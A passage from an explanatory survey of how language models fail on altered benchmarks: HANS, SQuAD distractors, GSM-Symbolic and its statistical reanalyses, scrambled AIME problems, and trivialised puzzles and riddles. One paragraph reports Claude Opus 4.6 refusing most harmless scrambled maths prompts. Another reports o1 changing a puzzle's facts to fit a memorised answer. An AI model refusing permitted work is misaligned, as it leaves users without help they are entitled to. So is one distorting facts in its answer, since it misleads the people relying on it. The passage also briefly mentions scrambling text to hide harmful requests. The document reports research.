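| DA (ignores word order) | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM (reads words in order) | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN (receives a grammatical analysis) | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Guessing would give 50%, so scores this low are good evidence that the systems were following the heuristics, not just failing on hard sentences. BERT got every pair wrong when the subject and object had swapped places, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". Other researchers had found that BERT could match verbs with their subjects, so it probably had the grammatical information it needed. McCoy and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned from MNLI to use that information here.

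HANS is not easy for people either. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, even after the researchers excluded more than half of them for missing simple control questions. Three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well whether the heuristics gave the right answer (75%) or the wrong one (77%), so they probably weren't using the heuristics.

When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates to the training data, BERT scored 100% on every part of the test. To check whether it had just memorised the templates, they left some out of training and tested BERT on those. The gain carried over in many cases. On one withheld template with a relative clause ("The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor"), accuracy rose from 1% to 93%.

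In other cases BERT had evidently learned a new shortcut. When the added pairs included passive sentences only where the hypothesis did not follow, BERT got every passive sentence wrong where the hypothesis did follow, though it had previously got them all right. A separate dataset tested comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another. Where word overlap was misleading, retraining raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% on short sentences but only from 26% to 33% on long ones.

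### How later language models do

Large language models no longer fail these tests almost completely, but those with published scores still had clear weaknesses. In *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on SQuAD passages with a sentence added by Wang and Bansal's method, and compared it with smaller models trained specifically on SQuAD.

| Model | Ordinary passages (F1) | With an added sentence (F1) |
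|---|---|---|
| BERT | 87.1% | 32.5% |
| DeBERTa | 93.7% | 46.4% |
| LUKE | 95.2% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5, one worked example | 88.2% | 70.8% |
| GPT-3.5, three worked examples | 89.6% | 68.0% |

On ordinary passages, GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher than BERT and lower than DeBERTa and LUKE, but the extra sentence lowered its score far less than theirs. This may be because it was not trained mainly on SQuAD, where word matching helps. Its 17-point loss may overstate the problem, because the comparison has no human baseline and Wang and Bansal had noticed that some of the added sentences do answer the question.

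GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and more recent studies use harder distractors. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) added four misleading paragraphs to questions that require combining several facts, and GPT-4's F1 score fell by 14 points. In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), a language model's accuracy on medical questions fell from 35% to 25% when its source documents included a passage designed to mislead it. A model that starts at 35% is far from the strongest available in 2026, but Akimitsu's irrelevant passages lowered almost every model's accuracy that year, and irrelevant clauses in arithmetic problems have had a similar effect. The Jeff Dean sentence would probably fool few current models, but additions that look more relevant still lower accuracy.

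*In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) gave models eight worked examples from MNLI and then tested them on 600 pairs from HANS. GPT-4 scored 97% where the heuristics were right and 64% where they were wrong. The 64% combines 94% on lexical overlap with 48% and 49% on the other two heuristics, so GPT-4 rarely made the crudest mistake but still often made the subtler ones. An older model, text-davinci-002, scored 91% where the heuristics were wrong but only 72% where they were right.

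Asking the models to describe the grammar of each sentence before answering often lowered their accuracy. On the misleading pairs, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 64% to 58%, and code-davinci-002's fell from 81% to 59%. These models were imitating a few written examples, so the result is weak evidence about later reasoning models, which are trained to work through intermediate steps.

Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on HANS and four similar benchmarks. The models did poorly on HANS without worked examples and much better with a few, and larger models did better than smaller ones. But the examples apparently came from each benchmark's own data, so the models had seen a little of what HANS was testing, whereas Mueller and colleagues took their examples from MNLI. Contamination probably doesn't explain the scores, because Madaan and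 colleagues found almost no HANS text in the training data of two models they had trained themselves. They also note that GPT-3 was the only major language model whose developers reported a score on any test of this type at its release, which helps explain why there is so little evidence about the strongest models.

Small models trained on MNLI still rely too heavily on lexical overlap. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI but only 9.5% on the HANS pairs where that overlap is misleading. *UNMASK* used a language model and statistical checks to find likely shortcuts in the data, then trained BERT to rely on them less. This raised BERT's score on those pairs to 54.3%, with large differences between training runs, and lowered its MNLI score by about one point. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) trained newer models, LLaMA and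 Qwen, on a small part of MNLI, with written guidance about the task as an extra training signal. Their HANS scores also improved, mostly on the pairs where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise.

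## Mathematics problems with changed names, numbers and wording

A system can answer a SQuAD question by matching words because the answer is always in the passage. The answer to an arithmetic problem usually isn't in the text, so a model has to calculate it or reproduce it from its training data. That data could include GSM8K, the best-known collection of such problems, because its questions and answers have been public since 2021. GSM8K contains more than 8,000 questions for schoolchildren that need only the four basic operations.

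### One hundred problems, fifty versions each

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of GSM8K's test questions into templates. In one question, a woman gets out toys for her nephew. She has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62, so there are 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14 balls. The template replaces the names and numbers with variables and sets a range for each. One version has 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals, 30 rings and 238 toys in total, so the answer is 90.

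The researchers, most of them at Apple, filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 questions, or 50 versions of a 100-question test. They reviewed ten samples from each template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

They then tested 25 models, each with eight worked examples in the prompt. All except OpenAI's two o1 models always picked the most probable next word, so their answers differed between versions only because the questions did. The table shows some of the results. The last two columns are for templates with two extra conditions and templates with one irrelevant clause.

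| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Phi-3 medium | 89% | 82.5% | 53.1% | 29.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names made little difference to the average score, while changing the numbers lowered it more. A model that had memorised an answer would show this pattern, because the answer stays correct when Sophie becomes Valeria but not when 62 becomes 238. A model that uses the right method but makes more mistakes with bigger numbers would also show it.

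Mirzadeh and colleagues propose the much broader hypothesis that current language models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate steps from their training data. They define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal. GPT-4o lost only 0.1 points when the names and numbers changed, so the first test supports their hypothesis for weaker models at most.

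The extra conditions are also poor evidence for it, because they make the problems harder for people too. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. The hardest version adds a third rate after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10, which brings the price to $18. Each added step is another chance to make a mistake. However, o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did slightly better with the two extra conditions than without them.

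### Whether the drop could be chance

Mirzadeh and colleagues compared each model's 50 scores on the new versions with its score on the original questions, which they treated as exact. Gemma 2 27B scored 92% on the original questions and averaged 88.3% on the new versions, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The 92% comes from only 100 questions and has a standard error of 2.7 points, so a drop of 3.7 points is unremarkable. If the 92% were exact, the drop would be ten standard errors, because the standard error of the average on the new versions is only 2.6/√50, or 0.36 points.

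Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, reanalysed the published scores with a test that allows for uncertainty in the scores on both the original and new versions. For 21 of the 25 models, the difference was not statistically significant, meaning that a difference at least that large would occur more than 5% of the time if the model were equally accurate on both versions. Three models did significantly worse on the new versions and one, Llama 3 8B, did significantly better. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the assumptions of this test.

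Two of the four significant results probably come from mistakes in the original table. For five base models, it lists exactly the same score and standard deviation on the new versions as for the related models trained to follow instructions. This makes Llama 3 8B appear to gain 13.6 points and Gemma 7B appear to lose 24.4. When other researchers ran the models again, Llama 3 8B lost 7.6 points and Gemma 7B lost 0.3, and none of the five pairs had matching scores.

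Ivanova and colleagues also point out that some variation between the 50 versions is expected. If a model answers each question correctly with probability $p$, its number of correct answers out of 100 has a variance of $100\,p(1-p)$. For GPT-4o, with $p = 0.949$, this gives a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and the actual figure was 1.9. The same formula explains why scores vary more on harder questions, because the variance increases as accuracy falls from 90% towards 50%, where it is greatest. Mirzadeh and colleagues had interpreted this greater variation as a sign that pattern-matching was becoming more difficult.

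The actual spread was narrower than the formula predicts because the questions are not independent. A model will probably solve nearly all 50 versions of the bouncy-ball problem or fail all of them, depending on whether it interprets the problem correctly. In the later rerun, Gemma 2 27B was either right every time or wrong every time on 56 of the 100 templates. Researchers who treat its 5,000 answers as independent can mistake the quirks of a few problems for a general weakness.

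### A separate difficulty for each problem

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reported the rerun in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They tested 20 of the original 25 models on the original questions and the 5,000 variants. All 20 had public weights and at most 27 billion parameters. They left out the proprietary models and the test with irrelevant clauses, so their criticism doesn't apply to either.

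Their analysis uses a mixed model, a standard tool in psychology for experiments in which many answers concern the same item. In the notation of statistical software, it is

$$\text{Correct} \sim \text{Variant} + (1\,|\,\text{Id}).$$

Written out, with $p$ as the probability of a correct answer, this means

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{Variant} + u_{\text{Id}}.$$

"Variant" is 0 for an original question and 1 for a rewritten one. The term $u_{\text{Id}}$ gives each template its own difficulty level, shared by the original and its 50 variants, so the coefficient $\beta_1$ measures whether rewriting a problem makes it harder.

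The result is easiest to read as an odds ratio, $e^{\beta_1}$, where 1 means no effect. For Gemma 2 9B the ratio was 0.43, so if the odds of solving an original problem were 4 to 1 (80%), the odds for its variants would be 1.72 to 1 (63%). The overall drop is smaller, at 8 points, because many problems are so easy or so hard for the model that changing the odds hardly affects the score.

To measure how uncertain each estimate was, Długosz and colleagues drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and refitted the statistical model. They did this 2,000 times for each language model. A drop that depends on a few unusual problems will shrink or disappear in many of these samples.

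The drop was significant for only eight of the 20 models. The table shows those eight. The last two columns come from a second analysis that adjusts for the size of the numbers in each question.

| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio | p-value | Odds ratio, allowing for number size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60% | 39.7% | 0.23 | <0.001 | 0.31 | <0.001 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 87% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.013 | 0.59 | 0.239 |
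| Gemma 2B | 19% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.030 | 0.49 | 0.081 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.024 | 0.40 | 0.013 |
| Mathstral 7B | 82% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.042 | 0.49 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.026 | 0.45 | 0.013 |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 31% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.043 | 0.58 | 0.133 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.66 | 0.207 |

Even the count of eight may be too high, because 20 tests at the 5% level can be expected to produce about one false positive. After a standard correction for multiple testing, only phi-2 remains significant.

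But the other 12 models may still have been affected. With only 100 templates, the analysis can easily miss a drop of 5 points, and 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants. The average loss was 5.3 points. Ivanova and colleagues also found weak evidence of a general decline across seven model families taken together.

So the variants are probably harder for these models on average, but this result doesn't show why. The agreement among the models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they all took the same 100 original questions, and anything that made the variants harder would have lowered all of their scores.

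### Larger numbers and familiar prompts

Larger numbers could have made the generated questions harder. In the bouncy-ball template, the total must be between 100 and 500 and the answer between 85 and 200. The original question had a total of 62 and an answer of 14, so the template cannot produce it.

Ivanova and colleagues estimated the effect of the number ranges from the models' accuracy on plain addition. Phi-3.5 mini would get all three operations right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is close to the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole test. For the instruction-trained Llama 3 8B, the difference was less than one point.

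Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that the numbers are still well within the range that models can handle. When they checked the calculations in Gemma 2 9B's answers, 98.9% were correct on the original questions and 98.3% on the variants. But if a problem takes four calculations and any mistake makes the answer wrong, the model would get 95.7% of the original questions and 93.4% of the variants right, a drop of 2.3 points with no change in its reasoning.

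Długosz and colleagues checked all the templates and found that the numbers in the variants were indeed larger overall. They then measured the numerical load of each question by adding up the logarithms of its whole numbers:

$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n$$

The original bouncy-ball question scores 5.1, and the version with 238 toys scores 7.4. Adding $\gamma$ to the mixed model separates the effect of larger numbers from other effects of rewriting the question. With this correction, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

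A drop can remain even after it loses statistical significance. For Phi-3.5 mini, the odds ratio moved much of the way towards 1, from 0.33 to 0.59, so larger numbers do seem to explain a good part of its drop. For Gemma 2B, it moved only from 0.42 to 0.49. Its drop was barely significant to begin with, so this small change was enough to make it non-significant.

One of Mistral's answers shows how an arithmetic slip can look like a failure to understand. The model added 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 instead of 148, then subtracted the total of 238 from 158. The result was negative, so it concluded that the problem contained an error.

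Długosz and colleagues asked the eight models for a short Python program instead of a written solution, so that the models did not have to do the arithmetic. Phi-2, which had dropped 20 points with written solutions, gained 4 points in one format and lost 2 in another, and neither difference was significant. This suggests that phi-2 could usually set up the new problems but could not calculate the answers reliably.

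The researchers also reworded the worked examples in the prompt while keeping the solutions in ordinary language. In this format, Phi-3.5 mini scored 73.0% on the originals and 72.8% on the variants. The drop disappeared mainly because the score on the originals fell by 14 points. We would expect this if the model did especially well on familiar questions in their familiar format, although Długosz and colleagues caution that the model could also just be very sensitive to formatting.

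Mirzadeh and colleagues also reply that someone who really understands a problem should solve it whatever the characters are called. This argument doesn't depend on the average drop. When they changed only the names, Gemma 2 9B still failed some versions of problems it had solved in the original. Larger numbers can't explain these failures. They show that the model was unreliable, but a capacity to reason can be unreliable, and nobody tested how consistent schoolchildren are on the same 50 versions.

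### Five smaller kiwis

The results with irrelevant clauses are much stronger, and Ivanova and colleagues found the drop significant for every model. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

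Phi-3 mini's score fell furthest, from 84% on the full GSM8K test to 18% on problems with an irrelevant clause added. This is the source of the widely quoted drop of 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues also showed models eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause, which made the right calculation plain. Some models hardly improved, while others that were weaker on the ordinary questions did much better. The researchers also tried eight different problems that contained such clauses, with solutions that ignored them. Llama 3 8B did no better with these examples, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

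A possible defence of the models is that the clauses aren't clearly irrelevant. Schoolbook problems rarely mention a number for no reason, so a solver may assume it matters. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this defence using new clauses, because Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote clauses for 1,000 of the template questions, 945 of them usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each was truly irrelevant, and kept only 117.

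On the unfiltered questions, the drop was about as large as in 2024. On the 117 filtered questions, it was between 0 and 2 points for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and none of these drops was distinguishable from zero. GPT-4o was the same version that was current in 2024, so its better result must come from the choice of clauses rather than improvements in the model.

Relying on a language model for that choice is a weakness. GPT-5.5 rejected "though last month they were on sale for €12 each" as ambiguous, but most people asked for today's price would ignore last month's. If it tends to label clauses ambiguous when they mislead language models, the filter removed many of the questions that the test was meant to include. Claude Opus 4.6 kept 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, and their judgments often differed. The drops were still indistinguishable from zero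 with Claude's selection, which makes the result more convincing.

The defence works for some clauses and not for others. A reader could reasonably wonder whether baskets that were "later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers" should change a basketball score, but small kiwis still belong in a count of kiwis. In another of the 2024 questions, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices. The question asks how much he should pay now and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and got $261.90. Testing people on the same questions could show which clauses are fair, but neither study did so.

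### The same calculation in a new story

Changing only the names and numbers in a problem leaves most of its wording unchanged. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) instead changed the story and kept the calculation. A question about a plague that infects people might become one about a rumour that spreads or a fire that breaks out, with the same numbers and answer. Language models wrote the new questions, either from the original question or from its solution, and a program checked that the numbers matched. Two people then reviewed each question and rejected fewer than 3%.

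Singh and colleagues rewrote questions from GSM8K, GSM-Symbolic and GSM-Plus, an earlier collection of variants that includes distracting information and changed operations. They tested 12 models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 14 configurations. All 14 did significantly worse on all three rewritten sets. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for some of them.

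| Model | GSM8K, new story | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-Symbolic, new story | GSM-Plus | GSM-Plus, new story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | −3.8 | −3.5 | −7.3 | −6.4 | −16.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −3.5 | −0.9 | −6.7 | −4.2 | −11.5 |
| o3 | −3.4 | −2.2 | −8.7 | −5.1 | −9.8 |
| GPT-5.1, minimal effort | −4.7 | −2.2 | −11.3 | −6.0 | −18.5 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | −2.6 | −1.3 | −7.6 | −3.8 | −9.1 |

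Singh and colleagues also give performance drop rates. For GPT-5 at medium effort, these are 1.6% on the rewritten GSM8K and 8.6% on the rewritten GSM-Plus. The rates must use a different baseline from the table, because the table's 2.6-point loss on GSM8K is at least 2.6% of any score. With either baseline, GPT-5 lost roughly 2% on the simplest set and 9% on the hardest.

These figures overstate how much a new story hurts performance, because Singh and colleagues filtered the rewritten questions by difficulty. They gave each one to three reference models (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) and kept every question on which the three disagreed. If all three were right, the question stayed only if its wording was moderately similar to the original, with a similarity score between 0.4 and 0.6. The filter was meant to remove questions that had become too easy or had hardly changed.

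Suppose the three reference models all solve the same 900 of 1,000 rewritten questions. A new model solves 99% of those 900 and 80% of the other 100, for an overall score of 97.1%. If the filter discards two thirds of the 900, the score falls to 94.3%, although the model and the remaining questions are unchanged. The original questions were not filtered this way, so part of the difference between the scores on the two sets comes from the filtering.

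It is hard to say how large this part is, but it grows as the filter gets stricter. When Singh and colleagues discarded every question of this kind, the average drop rate rose to about 28% on the combined variants. They kept the three reference models out of the main test, which prevents the most obvious unfairness, but questions that GPT-4o gets wrong are likely to be harder than average for GPT-4.1 too. The problem is worse for the edited logic puzzles whose writers checked that large models still got them wrong.

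Without the new stories and the filter, recent models lose very little accuracy. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model, 1,000 GSM-Symbolic variants and the original questions. Its accuracy fell from 97.9% on the originals to 96.6% on the variants. In 18 pairs it solved the original but failed the variant, and in 5 it did the reverse. If the pairs were independent, the 1.3-point drop would be 2.7 standard errors from zero. But the 1,000 pairs came from only 100 templates, so a few awkward problems could account for the drop.

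Kutakh also had Haiku write a Python program to solve each problem. Haiku's score fell from 97.2% to 95.5%, so removing the arithmetic did not reduce the drop as it had for phi-2. Haiku handles sums of this size well, and its mistakes are mostly in setting up the problem. It failed one question on every attempt in every format.

GPT-5 at medium effort also lost 1.3 points when only the names and numbers changed. The claim that models can't reason about school arithmetic was doubtful for the strongest models of 2024, and it is much harder to defend now that AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics. GSM-SEM adds evidence that strong models still make more mistakes when a problem is changed in several ways at once, though the size of the effect is uncertain because of the filter.

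### Edits that defeat the usual method

In all of these tests, the method that solves the original problem also solves the new one, so a model that has memorised methods instead of answers could pass them. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues made small edits to 279 difficult problems from a collection of competition mathematics so that the original method no longer worked.

For example, a problem might ask for the smallest value of $x + 1/x$ for positive $x$. A standard inequality gives 2, which occurs at $x = 1$. If an edit requires $x$ to be at least 2, the smallest value becomes 2.5. The inequality is still true, but anyone who applies it without checking whether $x$ can equal 1 will still answer 2.

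The reasoning model o1-mini scored 16.5 points lower on the edited problems, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 12.9 points lower. Huang and colleagues saw models apply a familiar technique without checking that it still worked. They call this a new form of memorisation, and found that showing a model the original problem and its solution made the memorisation worse.

This is closer to what Marcus means by superficial learning than a slip with larger numbers is. But the edits can also make a problem harder, and a student who has practised the standard technique might make the same mistake. The total drop therefore reflects both misapplied methods and ordinary difficulty, and separating the two requires examining the individual mistakes.

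### Competition problems in scrambled text

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, changed how the text of problems appears but left the mathematics alone. They applied 13 transformations to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a competition for American high-school students. Some reverse the order of the words or the letters within each word. Others write the text in a zigzag or around the edge of a rectangle, or alternate the letters of two problems. The prompt explains the transformation and tells the model to undo it before solving the problem.

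GPT-5.4 lost an average of only 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. Several open models lost far more, including Qwen3-30B (47%) and Nemotron-7B (53% or 54%; the paper gives both figures). Some models scored zero on particular transformations. All the models did fairly well on changes to whole words, such as inserting "not not" before a number.

The open models had the most trouble when the transformation broke words into single letters. Language models read text in chunks that are often several letters long, and scrambled letters no longer form the usual chunks. Accuracy also depended on the direction of the text. When the lines ran alternately left to right and right to left, Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems and Qwen3 solved 16%. When the same text ran down one column and up the next, Gemini solved 65% and Qwen3 about 1%.

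Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open models' reasoning is overfitted to ordinary text. But a model that can't decode the question never reaches the mathematics, so a wrong answer may not be evidence about its reasoning. Decoding also uses up tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and the researchers counted any answer that reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens as a failure. On the rectangle puzzles, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and solved none. The researchers describe the decoding as trivial for a person with pen and paper. This is plausible, but they tested no people, and decoding a long problem would be tedious.

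In a second experiment, which required no decoding, Golikov and colleagues put several ordinary competition problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Every open model they tested did worse on that problem than when it appeared alone, while the commercial models were less affected. In the open models they examined internally, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and later layers still went to the earlier problems during the last solution. They believe this distraction causes the errors, but the measurement shows only that the two occur together.

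Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% on the scrambled problems, almost as much as the weakest open model, but for a different reason. It refused to answer most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flag scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules, since people use such tricks to hide harmful requests. Counting refusals as failures makes sense for someone who needs an answer, but Claude's accuracy on the problems it attempted would be more useful for judging whether it can reason.

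## Well-known puzzles altered so that the answer is obvious

Huang and colleagues edited competition problems so that the usual method failed, but their edits may also have made the problems harder. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by making a famous puzzle trivial, much as they simplified the Atari games. A model that solves the original but fails the trivial version has probably reproduced the solution it knows from the original.

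### The chameleons

An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The puzzle is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour.

They can't. When a purple chameleon meets a yellow one, the island loses one of each and gains two maroon ones. With $P$, $Y$ and $M$ for the three counts,

$$(P,\,Y,\,M) \rightarrow (P-1,\;Y-1,\;M+2).$$

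The difference between purple and yellow stays the same, and the other two differences change by 3. The other kinds of meeting work the same way, so each difference keeps the same remainder when divided by 3. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both be zero, and so would the difference between them. But the differences start at 2, 2 and 4, and none of these is a multiple of 3, so none can ever become zero.

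If the island starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the solution doesn't require remainders. Each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and after 15 such meetings all 47 chameleons are maroon.

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 correctly answered "yes" to the altered puzzle, but it did so by adapting the proof for the original. It used the remainder of $P + 2Y$ when divided by 3, which no meeting can change. At the start, $P + 2Y$ is 45, so the remainder is 0. The remainder would also be 0 if all the chameleons were maroon, but 2 if they were all purple and 1 if they were all yellow. From this o1 concluded that they can all turn maroon.

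The conclusion is true but doesn't follow. A quantity that never changes can rule out an outcome, but it can't show that the outcome is reachable. On an island with only three purple chameleons, o1's quantity is 0, just as it would be if all three were maroon, yet they stay purple forever because there is no chameleon of another colour to meet. o1's answer omits the fact that the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off. Gemini 1.5 Pro used a similar argument, got a remainder wrong and answered "no".

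### Trivial versions of 97 puzzles

The altered chameleon puzzle comes from *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, in which Malek, Ge and colleagues collected 97 well-known puzzles and wrote a trivial version of each, which they call an "unpuzzle". Four people marked the answers and checked them for material that a model had wrongly carried over from the original puzzle or its solution, such as o1's argument about remainders. The table shows the results for seven of the ten models.

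| Model | Original puzzles | Trivial versions | Trivial versions with carried-over material |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | not assessed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 34 of 97 |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 38 of 97 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | not assessed |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 41 of 97 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 76 of 97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 80 of 97 |

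All ten models did worse on the trivial versions. Most of the wrong answers contained material carried over from the original puzzles, including 32 of o1's 39 and 63 of GPT-4o's 78. In 22 cases, o1 gave almost exactly the solution to the original puzzle. The markers could not check o3 and R1 for this because these models often gave only a final answer.

Some models had all the facts they needed and still gave the wrong answer. In one puzzle, four people with supplies have to cross a river in a boat that carries up to 100 kg. The trivial version raises the limit to 300 kg. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated the total load as 290 kg and noted that this was within the limit, but then wrote that the people couldn't all go at once and planned five crossings.

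In another case, o1 changed the facts to fit the old answer. In the original riddle, one duck has two ducks ahead of it, another has two behind it, and one is in the middle, so three ducks in a line are enough. The altered version has two ducks in front of a chicken, two behind it and one to its left, so there are five ducks. o1 still answered three, claiming that "the chicken" was one duck's nickname.

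These examples show that the failure is real, but the scores overstate how common it is, because the writers kept only edits that large models still got wrong.

### The same trivial puzzle in a new story

A model might also fail a trivial puzzle because it can't do the simple reasoning required. To test this, Malek and colleagues retold 64 of the trivial puzzles in new settings, with the same logic and answers. In one, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. Whenever fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team.

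| Model | Original | Trivial version | Trivial version, new story |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |

All nine models in this test did better with the new story, by 5 to 19 points. A model that couldn't work out that equal groups pair off should fail with football fans as well as with chameleons. If it succeeds with the fans but fails with the chameleons, the likely cause is the familiar wording of the chameleon puzzle. The model has learned to connect that wording with a particular solution, which it gives even when the numbers no longer fit.

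The way the researchers chose the questions exaggerates this effect. They kept a trivial version if models failed it, but a retold version only if the model that wrote it could solve it. Some improvement would therefore be likely even if memory played no part. Inability alone would not lead a model to call a chicken a duck, so the models' solutions are better evidence of memory.

Memory of the original puzzles may not explain the whole loss. On these 64 puzzles, o1 lost 27 points on the trivial versions and regained only 9 when the puzzles were given new stories. It may have recognised some of the puzzles in their new settings, or it may have had other trouble with simple questions.

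The results for o3 are harder to interpret, because it lost 13 points on the full set but nothing on these 64. Together, the two sets of scores would mean that o3 solved 38 of the remaining 33 originals, so they can't come from the same answers and marking.

### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini and colleagues, whose paper describes the "illusion illusion", ran a similar test with riddles and also gave it to people. They took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that solving it no longer required a trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The usual answer is that Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which is the next day.

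Nine models answered each question ten times. One hundred adults from Princeton University's participant pool each answered three original riddles and three altered ones. The table also shows how many of the 30 original riddles each model could reproduce almost word for word.

| | Riddles reproduced | Original riddles | Trick removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
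| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| Average of the models | | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | not tested | 50.5% | 80.5% |

People did much better on the altered riddles than on the originals, while every model did worse. In 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, the model answered as if there were a trick. People more often made the opposite mistake and took an original riddle literally.

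The researchers measured how well each model remembered the riddles by giving it the first 40% of each riddle's words and asking it to reproduce the rest exactly. They then compared how closely the model reproduced each riddle with how often it correctly answered the riddle and its altered version. Their statistical analysis allowed for some models being better than others and some riddles being easier.

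Better recall was associated with more correct answers to the original riddles and fewer to the altered ones. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 on the originals and by 0.76 on the altered versions. If a model had a 50% chance of answering an altered riddle correctly, the same increase in recall would lower that chance to 43%.

These opposite effects are the study's best evidence that memory causes the failures. If the models that recalled a riddle well were simply more capable or had read more, they should have done better on both versions. Instead, they failed the altered version more often, probably because the remembered answer got in the way.

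But a model that can reproduce a riddle can still answer the altered version correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the same share of the riddles, yet Gemini answered 86.0% of the altered questions correctly and Claude 34.6%. Gemini's result shows that learning from text that contains the riddles doesn't make the failure unavoidable, though the study doesn't explain why the two models differ.

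The comparison with people is also less even than it looks:

- **Time to think:** None of the models ran in thinking mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They had to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation, while people had no time limit.
- **Context:** Each person saw both kinds of question in one session and could have noticed that some had no trick. The models received every question separately.
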